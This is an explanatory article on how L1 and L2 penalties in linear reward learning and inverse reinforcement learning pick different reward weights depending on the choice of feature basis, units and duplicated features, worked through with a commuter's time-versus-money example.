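# How regularized reward weights depend on the choice of features

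## Linear reward models and why they need a penalty

A reward function gives a number to each state, action or outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so the reward function largely determines how the program will behave. Writing a good reward function by hand is difficult. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, closeness to the kerb, the number of lane changes and more. Although both of them could drive, neither believed they could state the exact trade-offs. Reward learning starts from what people do or prefer and infers a reward function that would account for it.

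Some people use these methods only to get a machine that behaves well, while others want to interpret the reward itself. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that psychologists and neuroscientists have begun to use these methods to estimate the rewards behind human and animal behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the learned weights as a person's value system, which describes how much each value matters to that person.

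Many different rewards usually fit the same behaviour, so a method needs another rule to choose among them. A common rule is to prefer small weights or few nonzero ones. Which weights count as small can depend on how someone happened to express the features.

### Reward as a weighted sum

A linear reward model has the form

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

The φs are reward features, which are measurable properties of a state, action or outcome. The numbers w₁ to wₖ form the weight vector w. The feature basis is the list of features, including their units.

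A commuter choosing between ways of getting to work might score each trip on two features, where φ₁ is the number of ten-minute blocks the trip saves compared with the usual one and φ₂ is the number of dollars it saves. With weights (3, 4), a trip that saves twenty minutes and one dollar earns 3×2 + 4×1 = 10 points. Time and money are standard choices of feature. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also lists trip duration (in seconds) and trip cost (in dollars) among its examples.

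Linearity restricts a reward model less than it seems to, because the features can be arbitrarily complicated. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, any finite table of rewards is a linear model. Each entry gets its own feature, equal to 1 for that entry and 0 everywhere else, and the weights are the rewards in the table.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers w from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. When the reward is linear, the value of a policy π is w·μ(π),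 where μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under π. For a given w, the value therefore depends on the policy only through these totals, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations.

The other main source of data is pairwise preferences: a person looks at two courses of events, A and B, and says which is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, learn weights this way for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. In one version they use the standard Bradley–Terry model of noisy choice,

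P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(Φ_A − Φ_B)))

where Φ is the total of each feature over the course of events. In the other version they assume no noise. A strict preference then becomes an inequality on w, and a judgement that A and B are equally good becomes an equation, w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) = 0.

### What choices leave open

In both versions, the weights affect the predicted choices only through differences between the options' features. Suppose a change d to the weights satisfies d·(Φ_A − Φ_B) = 0 for every pair the person compared. Then adding any multiple of d to w does not change the predictions for those choices. Such a d is an undetermined direction, and the weight vectors that fit the choices equally well are the data-consistent weights.

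Some of this freedom is harmless. If choices carry no noise, doubling every weight changes no choice, and a reward of zero everywhere also fits because it makes all behaviour equally good. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) gives both examples. Shi and Knox set the overall scale by fixing the length of w at 1, because only its direction affects which option wins. In the Bradley–Terry model, the noise determines the scale, since larger weights predict more consistent choices.

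Fixing the scale does not help with features that always move together. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for an expert who acts with some randomness, two weight vectors produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the subspace of directions along which the fitting loss does not change. This subspace depends on the environment and the features, not on the weights, and watching the expert for longer in the same environment will not shrink it.

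The commuter's case is about as simple as this gets. Suppose that every option on offer bundles two ten-minute blocks saved with one dollar saved, perhaps because the only alternative to the usual train is a particular bus. To fix the scale, let a certain coffee voucher define 10 points, and suppose the commuter finds the bundle exactly as good as the voucher. The data then amount to one equation:

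2w₁ + w₂ = 10

With w₁ on the horizontal axis of a graph and w₂ on the vertical, the weights consistent with the data form a straight line with slope −2 that crosses the vertical axis at 10 and the horizontal axis at 5. The line continues in both directions into negative weights. The undetermined direction is (1, −2), because adding one point per block of time and subtracting two points per dollar leaves the bundle's value unchanged. Here are five points on the line.

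| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Points for the bundle | Points for saving $1 and no time | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| (3, 4) | 10 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| (6, −2) | 10 | −2 | 8 | 40 |

The first row describes somebody who cares only about money, and the last describes somebody who would prefer not to save any. Both fit the observed choices equally well, but their predictions differ once the transport authority offers a cheaper ticket for the same slow train.

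The best way to separate features that are correlated in real life is to ask about outcomes in which they vary independently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues invent such outcomes by drawing each feature's value separately from its likely range. Someone working from records of past behaviour can't do that. Correlated features are also common outside toy examples. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that correlations among values complicated their attempt to learn value systems from simulated route choices on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

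### The two penalties

When the data run out, the usual step is to add a cost on the weights themselves. The method then looks for the w that minimizes

(misfit to the data) + λ × (penalty on w)

where λ, a number chosen by the analyst, sets how much the penalty counts. The L2 penalty is the sum of squared weights, w₁² + … + wₖ², familiar to statisticians from ridge regression. The L1 penalty is the sum of absolute weights, |w₁| + … + |wₖ|, as in the lasso. (Both also have a reading as prior beliefs about the weights.) If λ is tiny, the data decide everything they can decide, and the penalty picks the smallest vector among those that remain.

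For the commuter, the smallest L2 answer follows from substituting w₂ = 10 − 2w₁ into the sum of squares:

w₁² + (10 − 2w₁)² = 5w₁² − 40w₁ + 100

The slope of this expression, 10w₁ − 40, is zero at w₁ = 4, which gives w₂ = 2. On the graph, (4, 2) is the point on the line nearest the origin. The shortest route from the origin meets the line at a right angle, so it runs in the direction (2, 1), the proportions of the bundle. The L2 penalty therefore divides the credit between time and money, and gives more to the feature that the bundle contains more of.

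With the L1 penalty, the solution is (5, 0), where the sum of absolute weights reaches its minimum of 5. This solution gives all the credit to time and none to money. Between (0, 10) and (5, 0), each unit added to w₁ lowers w₂ by 2, so the sum falls by 1 and equals 10 − w₁. Beyond (5, 0), w₂ is negative and the sum rises as 3w₁ − 10. To the left of (0, 10), w₁ is negative and the sum is above 10. The points at a given L1 distance from the origin form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and as the diamond grows, it first touches the line at a corner. One weight is exactly zero at each corner, which is why L1 penalties tend to produce sparse answers, meaning answers with few non-zero weights in a stated basis.

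People use these penalties for somewhat different reasons, one of which is stability. Suppose the commuter also rates a second option, with two blocks and $1.10 saved. If the two ratings are 10 and 10.2 points, the weights that fit both are (4, 2). If the second rating drops to 9.9, the exact fit becomes (5.5, −1), so a change of 0.3 points in one rating makes the commuter appear to dislike saving money. With squared error and an L2 penalty with λ = 0.1, the weights are roughly (3.92, 2.06) before the change and (3.92, 1.91) after it.

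The L2 penalty also guarantees a unique answer if the misfit is convex (bowl-shaped), as it is for squared error and for the Bradley–Terry model. The L1 penalty usually gives a unique answer too, but sometimes several answers tie. If the bundle had held one block and one dollar, every split of the 10 points between two non-negative weights would have had the same L1 size. The advantage of L1 is that it tends to leave few nonzero weights, which makes the result easier to explain. For example, (5, 0) means that this commuter cares about time and not money. But that claim is much stronger than the data support, because they contain no observation of time and money separately.

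### Penalties in inverse reinforcement learning

A large set of rewards can all make the observed policy optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue and propose heuristics to remove it. Zhu and colleagues restate the problem for a finite set of states, where the unknown is a vector r with one reward per state. The constraints require that in every state the expert's action leads to at least as much expected future value as any other action. A reward that is the same in all states meets the constraints trivially, so the objective has two terms to choose among the rewards that satisfy them. The first favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, summed over the states. The second subtracts λ times the L1 norm of r, on the view that a reward should be as sparse as possible. A cap on each state's reward stops the margins from growing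 without limit.

That penalty applies directly to the rewards, without explicit features. But a table of rewards is a linear model with one on/off feature per state, so the penalty is an L1 penalty on the weights in that basis. "Simple" here means that few states have nonzero reward. Brown University's 2024 lecture slides on the paper describe a variant for problems with too many states for a table. It represents the reward as a linear combination of features and bounds the norm of the feature weights directly.

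Twenty-five years later the formulation is still in use. Zhu and colleagues rewrote it so that standard convex-optimization software can solve it, and they show that the best reward is zero everywhere once λ reaches a critical value. They suggest setting λ just below that value to get the "simplest" reward. In a test on a 16-by-16 grid with a known reward and λ = 2, the recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would be a perfect match up to scale) and led to the same action in 94% of states. That is a good result for imitation, but the recovered reward still differs noticeably from the true one.

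Abbeel and Ng use a bound instead of Ng and Russell's penalty. Their features lie between 0 and 1, and they assume that the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, which keeps rewards bounded. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy, then finds the weight vector, of L2 length at most 1, under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the earlier policies and repeats until the margin is below a small tolerance ε. Without the bound, the algorithm could increase the margin indefinitely by scaling up the weights. In a footnote, Abbeel and Ng acknowledge the switch from an L1 assumption to an L2 bound. Their guarantee still holds because a vector's L2 length never exceeds its L1 length. Neu and Szepesvári add, however, that the method requires the correct feature scales.

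The guarantee concerns performance, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not recover the expert's reward. The switch between L1 and L2 bounds therefore matters to anyone who wants to interpret the weights. Suppose the expert's feature expectations exceed those of the only other policy by (2, 1), as in the commuter example. Under an L2 bound of 1, the weights with the largest margin are about (0.89, 0.45), which point the same way as (4, 2). Under an L1 bound of 1, they are (1, 0), which point the same way as (5, 0). Bounding a norm of the weights imposes the same preference as penalizing it.

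Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, combine the L1 and L2 penalties, a mixture known as the elastic net. They learn the cost function of a moving point or a robot arm (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed) from a single demonstration, with features for reaching the goal, avoiding obstacles and keeping movements small. They penalize each update of the weights rather than the weights themselves, aiming to change only the weights of the most important features at each step. The final weights need not be the smallest that fit, but the size of an update in the chosen basis still influences which weights change first. It's hard to say how much the penalty contributes. A version without it failed to recover a good cost on a task with four obstacles, but that version also lacked the check on each step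 and the extra shortened trajectories.

In each of these methods, the size of a weight depends on the basis, which someone chose before the fitting began. The commuter's (4, 2) and (5, 0) come from counting time in ten-minute blocks. An analyst could have counted minutes, or replaced the two features with two mixtures of them, and still described the same trips, choices and possible rewards. But the smallest weights might then describe a different commuter.

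## How weights and penalties change when features are re-expressed

Counting time in minutes instead of ten-minute blocks multiplies the commuter's first feature by ten. Replacing time and money with their sum and their difference changes both features at once. In both cases, the new features are φ' = Aφ, where A is an invertible matrix, so the old features can be recovered from the new ones. This kind of change is called a re-expression. It does not change the span, which is the set of reward functions that some weighting of the features can produce.

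### The transformation rule

To keep the same reward function after a re-expression, an analyst has to change the weights. Since φ = A⁻¹φ',

w·φ = wᵀA⁻¹φ' = (A⁻ᵀw)·φ'

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A⁻¹. The new weights are therefore

w' = A⁻ᵀw

If the feature is measured in minutes instead of blocks, at 10 minutes per block, the weight changes from 3 points per block to 0.3 points per minute. Every trip still earns the same reward, so the model predicts the same choices.

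The weight vector has a different size, though. Its L2 penalty in the new basis is

|w'|² = wᵀA⁻¹A⁻ᵀw = wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w

Penalizing squared weights in the new basis is equivalent to penalizing a different quadratic expression in the old weights, which can be larger in some directions than in others for weights of the same length. On the graph of w₁ against w₂, the points with equal penalty now form ellipses around the origin instead of circles. The smallest ellipse that reaches the line of data-consistent weights will usually touch it somewhere other than (4, 2). The L1 penalty becomes the sum of the absolute entries of A⁻ᵀw, so its diamond becomes another parallelogram. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains the problem with ridge regression similarly, noting that the size of each coefficient depends on the scale of its feature, but the same penalty applies to all coefficients.

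Unpenalized regression doesn't have this problem. Least squares finds the predictions closest to the ratings among all those that some weighting of the features can produce. Re-expressing the features doesn't change that set, so the closest predictions stay the same and the weights follow the rule above. *Fitted value shrinkage* (Ham and Rothman, 2023) gives this argument and lists ridge, the lasso and several newer penalties for which it fails. *Penalization-induced shrinking without rotation in high dimensional GLM regression* (2022) makes the same point about generalized linear models, which include the Bradley–Terry model.

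Some re-expressions matter even though few people would think of them as modelling decisions. Ham and Rothman give the example of coding a categorical variable. To include the mode of transport, an analyst usually picks one mode as the reference and adds an on/off feature for each of the others. With three or more modes, switching the reference from train to bus changes a penalized fit, although both codings describe the same trips.

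*Characterizing the invariances of learning algorithms using category theory* (Harris, 2019) works through ridge regression with one feature and one observation. Suppose the observed option has a feature value of b and a rating of 1. Ridge regression gives the feature a weight of b/(b² + λ), so the predicted rating is b²/(b² + λ). If a change of unit multiplies the feature by c, the predicted rating becomes b²c²/(b²c² + λ). Unless c is 1 or −1, the two predictions agree only when λ is zero.

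### Re-expressions that preserve a penalty

The L2 penalty ranks weight vectors in the same order in both bases if and only if A is a rotation or reflection times a constant. To see why A must have this form, suppose the order is the same and consider all weight vectors of length 1. They have equal penalties in the old basis, so they must also have equal penalties in the new one, which means that wᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹w is the same for all of them. A quadratic expression that is constant over the unit sphere is a multiple of the squared length, so AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix, and A is therefore a rotation or reflection times a constant.

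Multiplying every feature by the same constant c does not change which data-consistent weight vector is smallest. But c matters when λ is large enough for the penalty to trade off against fit to the data, because the scaling has the same effect as dividing λ by c².

Far fewer re-expressions preserve the ranking under the L1 penalty. To do so, A must map the L1 diamond, whose corners lie on the axes, to a scaled copy of itself. Linear maps take corners to corners, so A must map each axis to an axis and stretch them all by the same amount. A can therefore only reorder the features, flip their signs and scale them all equally. A 45-degree rotation preserves the ranking under L2 but not under L1, because it turns the diamond into a square with sides parallel to the axes.

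*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves that rotating the features doesn't change the predictions of logistic regression with an L2 penalty, because rotating the weights with the features leaves both w·φ and w·w unchanged. The proof also applies to pairwise preferences under the Bradley–Terry model, which is logistic regression on the differences between the options' features.

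Ng regards the L1 penalty's dependence on the axes as a strength. For any method that is unaffected by rotations, the number of training examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features. With an L1 penalty, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, L1-penalized logistic regression kept a very low error rate even with 1,000 features in total, while the error of the L2 version approached 50%, no better than guessing. But the relevant quantity was one of the listed features. If it had been an even mixture of all 1,000, L1 would not have had this advantage. The L1 penalty works well when there is good reason to think that the true reward is sparse in the chosen basis.

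### Any data-consistent weights can be the smallest

How far can a choice of basis move the answer? Suppose first that the data consist of one equation, w·x = v, where x lists the features of an observed option and v is its rating. For the commuter, x = (2, 1) and v = 10. In a new basis the option's features are x' = Ax, and the smallest weight vector that fits points in the same direction as x', so it is vx'/(x'·x'). Converting back with w = Aᵀw' and writing M for AᵀA gives

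w = vMx / (xᵀMx)

With no re-expression, M is the identity matrix and the formula gives (4, 2). M can be any positive definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix for which zᵀMz is positive whenever z is not zero, because every such matrix equals AᵀA for some invertible A. A weight vector w is therefore the smallest in some basis if Mx is a positive multiple of w for some positive definite M (taking v to be positive; if it is negative, reverse the signs of x and v). Multiplying Mx = w on the left by xᵀ gives xᵀMx = w·x, so w·x must be positive. The same requirement arises when numerical analysts estimate a function's curvature from successive steps, and *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) calls it the curvature condition. Every w consistent with the data satisfies it, since w·x = v and v is positive.

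The condition is also sufficient, which can be proved by building a basis. The first new feature is the reward w·φ, and the others are independent combinations of the old features that equal zero for the observed option. The first feature equals v there, so it is not a mixture of the others, and this is a proper re-expression. The observed option now has features (v, 0, …, 0). Any weight vector that fits must put a weight of exactly 1 on the first feature but can put any weights on the others. The smallest such vector sets the other weights to zero, which leaves the reward w·φ. This vector is also the smallest under the L1 penalty.

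For instance, the weights (6, −2) describe a commuter who would prefer not to save money. If the features are re-expressed as 6φ₁ − 2φ₂ and φ₁ − 2φ₂, the bundle of two blocks and one dollar scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second. The smallest weights consistent with the data are then (1, 0), which describe the same commuter.

More data do not block the construction. Suppose that there are options x₁ to xₙ with ratings v₁ to vₙ, and that w fits all of them. Multiply each option's features by its rating and add up the results:

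s = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

Every weight vector that fits the data gives s the same score, v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ². If any rating is nonzero, this score is positive, and the argument holds with s in place of x. If all the ratings are zero, the zero vector fits the data and is the smallest in every basis.

Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020) prove the L2 result differently in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*. For any weight vector that fits the data, they construct a quadratic measure of length under which it is the shortest vector that fits. Choosing such a measure is equivalent to choosing M. The formula for w also extends to several equations when the observed options' feature vectors are linearly independent. If these feature vectors are the rows of a matrix X and the ratings are in a vector v, then w = MXᵀ(XMXᵀ)⁻¹v. Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020) derive this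 formula in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, a study of training algorithms.

A similar result holds for noise-free preferences and for margin methods such as Abbeel and Ng's. Vaswani and colleagues show that any weight vector that gets every comparison right has the widest margin under some quadratic norm. The construction above still works if x is replaced with the comparison that w gets right by the narrowest margin.

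Every reward consistent with the data has the smallest weights in some basis, so defending a reward on the grounds that its weights are the smallest also requires a reason for choosing the basis. The bases used to show this include the answer as a feature, and nobody would choose such a basis without already knowing the answer. The result therefore doesn't indicate how much two sensible analysts would disagree.

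### Where more data help

For directions that the data cover, the choice of basis matters less and less as data accumulate. Ridge regression shows this most clearly. An analyst can first rotate the features, which is harmless under L2, so that the data separate into independent directions. For each direction, let h be the sum of the squared feature values in that direction over all the rated options. This number measures how much information the data contain about the weight in that direction. The ridge estimate is the unpenalized estimate multiplied by

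h / (h + λ)

*Bayesian Global-Local Regularization* (2025) calls these factors shrinkage weights. A factor near 1 means that the penalty has little effect on the estimate, and a factor near 0 means that it shrinks the estimate almost to zero.

Suppose that λ = 1 and h = 4, so the factor is 0.8. A second analyst uses a unit ten times smaller, which makes the feature values ten times as large. For this analyst, h is 400 and the factor is 0.998, so their predictions differ by about a fifth. With a hundred times as many ratings, the two factors are 0.998 and 0.99998, and the choice of unit hardly matters. (This assumes that the misfit is a total over all the ratings. If the analysts use the average misfit and leave λ alone, the penalty keeps pace with the data and the gap never closes.)

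Features that nearly always vary together need far more data. For the commuter's two nearly identical options, which saved $1 and $1.10, h is only about 0.004 along the direction that trades time against money. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 0.04, which is why the penalized weights barely changed when one rating changed. To raise the factor to 0.9, the commuter would have to rate each option about 230 times.

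If the options never vary in some direction, h is exactly zero. The factor is then zero for every positive λ, however small, as *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) notes in passing. Further ratings of the same options leave h at zero. Two analysts with different bases will agree about which directions are undetermined, because the transformation rule maps undetermined directions in one basis to undetermined directions in the other. They disagree about which point to choose along those directions, because each drops a perpendicular from the origin to the set of data-consistent weights, and only rotations, reflections and equal scalings preserve right angles.

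### Penalties as prior beliefs

A Bayesian would describe the penalty as a prior, a probability distribution over the weights representing the analyst's beliefs before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data given the weights. The negative logarithm of this product is the misfit plus the penalty, up to a constant, so the penalized answer is the most probable weight vector. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (Qiu, Rudner and colleagues, 2023) gives the two standard cases. A Gaussian prior centred on zero corresponds to the L2 penalty, and a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, corresponds to L1. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (Hu and Hodgkinson, 2026) uses a wider family of priors that covers penalties on other powers of the weights. For ridge regression, λ is the variance of the noise in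 the ratings divided by the variance of the prior.

Re-expressing the features changes nothing if the analyst transforms the prior to match. Suppose the weights w have independent Gaussian priors with variance τ². The new weights w' = A⁻ᵀw then have a Gaussian prior with covariance matrix τ²(AAᵀ)⁻¹, and the matching penalty is w'ᵀAAᵀw'. This equals |w|², so each reward function has the same penalty as before. A Laplace prior transforms the same way, and its penalty becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Aᵀw'.

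Changing variables multiplies a probability density by an extra factor. For a linear change, this factor is constant and can't move the maximum. Qiu and colleagues show that a suitable nonlinear change can make any setting of the parameters the most probable one. But re-expressing features changes the weights only linearly, so the extra factor can't be the source of the effect described here.

Regularized weights come to depend on the choice of features when analysts apply the same default settings in each basis. Suppose one analyst counts time in ten-minute blocks and gives the time weight a prior standard deviation of 5 points per block. A colleague counts minutes and, using the same defaults, gives it a standard deviation of 5 points per minute, which is 50 points per block. The two analysts then hold quite different beliefs about how much commuters care about time, probably without noticing.

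*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) identifies a similar problem in neural networks. Measuring the length of a vector requires a matrix. People usually take it to be the identity and leave it out of the notation, so they forget to convert it when they change coordinates. The fix is to write the L2 penalty as wᵀGw, with G equal to the identity, and to replace G with AGAᵀ when the features change. This makes the answer consistent between bases, but it doesn't justify choosing the identity in the first basis.

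Reading the penalty as a prior also explains why the two data regimes differ so much. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) contrasts ordinary problems, where the prior's influence often fades as data grow, with problems where the data can only narrow the answer down to a set. Within that set, the prior keeps its influence however much data arrive. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) states this exactly: given the part of the answer that the data determine, the probabilities for the rest are the same after seeing the data as before. Once the analyst knows that the bundle is worth 10 points, any opinion about where the commuter falls along the line comes from the prior.

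The data can still help indirectly if the analyst has reliable knowledge that links the two parts. For example, if nobody dislikes saving time or money, both weights are non-negative, and a bundle worth 10 points limits the time weight to between 0 and 5 points per block. This range describes the same set of reward functions in every basis if the analyst converts the restriction along with the weights.

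### Fitting without a penalty

It might seem that an analyst could avoid all this by setting λ to zero. But a fitting program still has to return some weight vector, and the usual method, gradient descent, has a preference of its own. It starts from an initial guess and repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the misfit fastest. For squared error and a single rated option, each step has the form

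w ← w + η(v − w·x)x

where η is a small positive number. Every step is a multiple of x. Starting from (0, 0), the commuter's weights therefore move in a straight line along the direction (2, 1) until they fit the rating, at (4, 2). This is the L2 answer, although nobody imposed a penalty.

With several options, each step is a mixture of the observed feature vectors, so the weights stay within the set of such mixtures. Exactly one vector in that set is consistent with the data, and it is the shortest data-consistent vector. Any other differs from it by an undetermined direction, which is perpendicular to all the observed feature vectors and so adds length. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give this argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* and add that, from any other starting point, gradient descent finds the data-consistent vector closest to the start.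 Computing each step from a random subset of the data does not change which vector it finds.

Running gradient descent in a new basis changes the destination in exactly the way that penalizing there does. The new weights w' move along Ax, so the corresponding old weights, Aᵀw', move along AᵀAx = Mx and stop at vMx/(xᵀMx), the formula from before. Researchers call this effect implicit regularization. (Natural-gradient methods modify the steps to compensate for the choice of coordinates.)

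The L1 answer can also arise without a penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, shows that if the program stores each weight as the square of another number and adjusts those numbers, starting very close to zero, it ends up at the non-negative weights with the smallest L1 size. For the commuter, these are (5, 0). *Deep learning* (2021) concludes that the optimization method and the parametrization are both crucial to which solution emerges.

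With preference data, if some weight vector gets every comparison right, gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry model never converges, because larger weights always fit better. Gunasekar and colleagues describe how, under logistic loss, which is also the Bradley–Terry loss, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches the one with the widest margin. The margin is measured relative to the L2 length of the weights, so this direction also depends on the basis.

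Harris proves that when the data leave a direction undetermined, no rule for choosing among the data-consistent weights can be invariant if it uses only the feature values and ratings of the observed options. Suppose that a second analyst in the commuter example keeps φ₁ but replaces φ₂ with φ₁ − φ₂, the blocks of time saved minus the dollars saved. The bundle's features are still (2, 1), because 2 − 1 = 1. Both analysts feed identical numbers into the rule, so they get identical weights. If these are (4, 2), the second analyst's reward is 4φ₁ + 2(φ₁ − φ₂) = 6φ₁ − 2φ₂, which again implies that the commuter would prefer not to save money, even though nobody chose this basis to produce that result.

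A rule that returns (5, 0) gives the same reward after this change, since it puts no weight on the second feature. It gives a different reward if the second analyst instead keeps φ₂ and replaces φ₁ with 2φ₁ − 2φ₂, which also leaves the bundle at (2, 1). Only the weights (0, 0) describe the same reward after each of these changes, and they don't fit the rating. An invariant rule needs more input, such as a list of other trips the commuter might face, or a belief about commuters that someone can state without mentioning the features.

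## Rescaling and duplicating features

Routine choices about features can also change the reward weights substantially. An analyst has to choose a unit for money, and may include two measures of the same thing without noticing.

### Changing a unit

Suppose the analyst counts the commuter's savings in quarters instead of dollars. The new money feature is φ₂' = 4φ₂, and the bundle of two ten-minute blocks and one dollar becomes two blocks and four quarters. The rating of 10 points then requires

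2w₁ + 4w₂' = 10

where w₂' is in points per quarter. The smallest L2 weights are proportional to the bundle's features, (2, 4), which makes them (1, 2). Two points per quarter is eight points per dollar, so in the original units the answer is (1, 8). It was (4, 2) when the analyst counted dollars.

Under L1, the analyst can explain the rating with 5 points per block, at a penalty of 5, or with 2.5 points per quarter, at a penalty of 2.5. Money now has the smaller penalty, so the weights in the original units change from (5, 0) to (0, 10). The commuter, who seemed to care only about time, now seems to care only about money.

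The predictions change along with the weights. Suppose the transport authority can either make the usual train ten minutes faster or cut its fare by a dollar. The L2 weights fitted with fares in dollars predict a preference for the faster train, by 4 points to 2, while those fitted with fares in quarters predict a preference for the cheaper ticket, by 8 points to 1.

A weight is measured in points per unit of its feature. A commuter who values a dollar at 2 points has a weight of 20 per ten-dollar bill, 2 per dollar or 0.02 per penny. These weights describe the same preference, but the L1 penalty on them is 20, 2 or 0.02, and the L2 penalty is 400, 4 or 0.0004. A larger unit makes the feature's numerical values smaller, so a given reward requires a larger weight, which is penalized more. The penalty therefore shifts credit to other features that fit the data equally well.

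In general, let φ₂' = cφ₂, so that c is the number of new units in a dollar. The L2 answer, converted back to points per block and per dollar, is

w₁ = 20/(4 + c²), w₂ = 10c²/(4 + c²)

The L1 answer depends on whether the penalty for using time alone, 5, is smaller than the penalty for using money alone, 10/c. The two penalties are equal at c = 2, when the analyst counts money in half-dollars.

| Unit of money | c | L2 answer (per block, per dollar) | L1 answer (per block, per dollar) |
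|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dollars | 0.1 | (4.99, 0.02) | (5, 0) |
| Dollar | 1 | (4, 2) | (5, 0) |
| Half-dollar | 2 | (2.5, 5) | any split from (5, 0) to (0, 10) |
| Quarter | 4 | (1, 8) | (0, 10) |
| Cent | 100 | (0.002, 9.996) | (0, 10) |

At the switching point, the bundle contains two units of each feature. On either side of that point, L1 gives all the credit to whichever feature has more units in the bundle. L2 shifts the credit gradually and splits the 10 points evenly at the switching point.

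When the data contain some information about every weight, a change of unit has a smaller effect, though not always a negligible one. Introduction to Machine Learning's *Lasso vs. Ridge*, a set of lecture slides, gives an example with five features whose true weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With least squares, changing the fifth feature from metres to centimetres only divides its estimated weight by 100, from 5.205 to 0.052. With ridge regression and λ = 10, all five estimates change. The fifth goes from 4.636 per metre to 0.051 per centimetre, or about 5.1 per metre, so it is shrunk much less than before. The first rises from 0.709 to 0.802.

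According to the slides, the other weights can grow because the fifth now uses up less of the penalty. That is right if the method puts a fixed limit on the total size of the weights. With λ fixed, as it is here, there is no such limit, and the other weights change only because the features are correlated in the sample. The slides add that, with the lasso, a change of unit can remove a feature from the model, especially one that is highly correlated with another.

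The same thing happens in inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's method gave weights in the direction (4, 2) when the expert led the only other policy by two blocks and one dollar. Measuring money in quarters changes the lead to (2, 4), and the resulting weights, converted back to dollars, point in the direction (1, 8). Neu and Szepesvári criticized the method for needing the correct scales and proposed an alternative intended to work when the analyst knows the features only vaguely. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) counts the choice of features, including their scaling, as prior knowledge that the analyst supplies.

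A change of units rescales squared features even more. Mehrdad and colleagues use costs that are quadratic in the distance to a goal or an obstacle. Switching from metres to centimetres would multiply the distance by 100 but the squared distance by 10,000.

### Listing a feature more than once

An analyst can also change the answer by listing a feature twice. This keeps the span the same, but it isn't strictly a re-expression because the list gets longer. If k features all equal φ₂, only the sum of their weights, W, affects the reward.

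The bundle's features are now (2, 1, 1, …, 1), with k ones. The smallest L2 weights are proportional to this list, so each copy gets a weight of 10/(4 + k), and the total for money is

W = 10k/(4 + k)

This is 2 points per dollar with one copy, 5 with four, and 8 with sixteen. The weight on time falls from 4 to 2.5 and then to 1 as the number of copies increases.

These are the answers for dollars, half-dollars and quarters. The match is exact, because k copies of a feature have the same effect under L2 as one copy multiplied by √k. Spreading a total weight of W evenly over k copies costs

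k × (W/k)² = W²/k

and an even spread is the cheapest one, since squaring penalizes large weights disproportionately. If the analyst instead keeps one copy and multiplies it by √k, the weight that gives the same reward is W/√k, which also costs W²/k. The predictions and the penalty agree for every W, so the two fits agree whatever the data and whatever λ is.

Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that ridge regression gives identical features identical weights, and adds that these sum to the weight a single copy would have had. The sum is only approximately the same, and only when the data strongly constrain the feature's weight. For a feature with h = 4 and λ = 1, the shrinkage factor h/(h + λ) is 0.8. Four copies raise h to 16 and the factor to about 0.94. For the commuter, however small λ is, four copies give money 5 points instead of 2.

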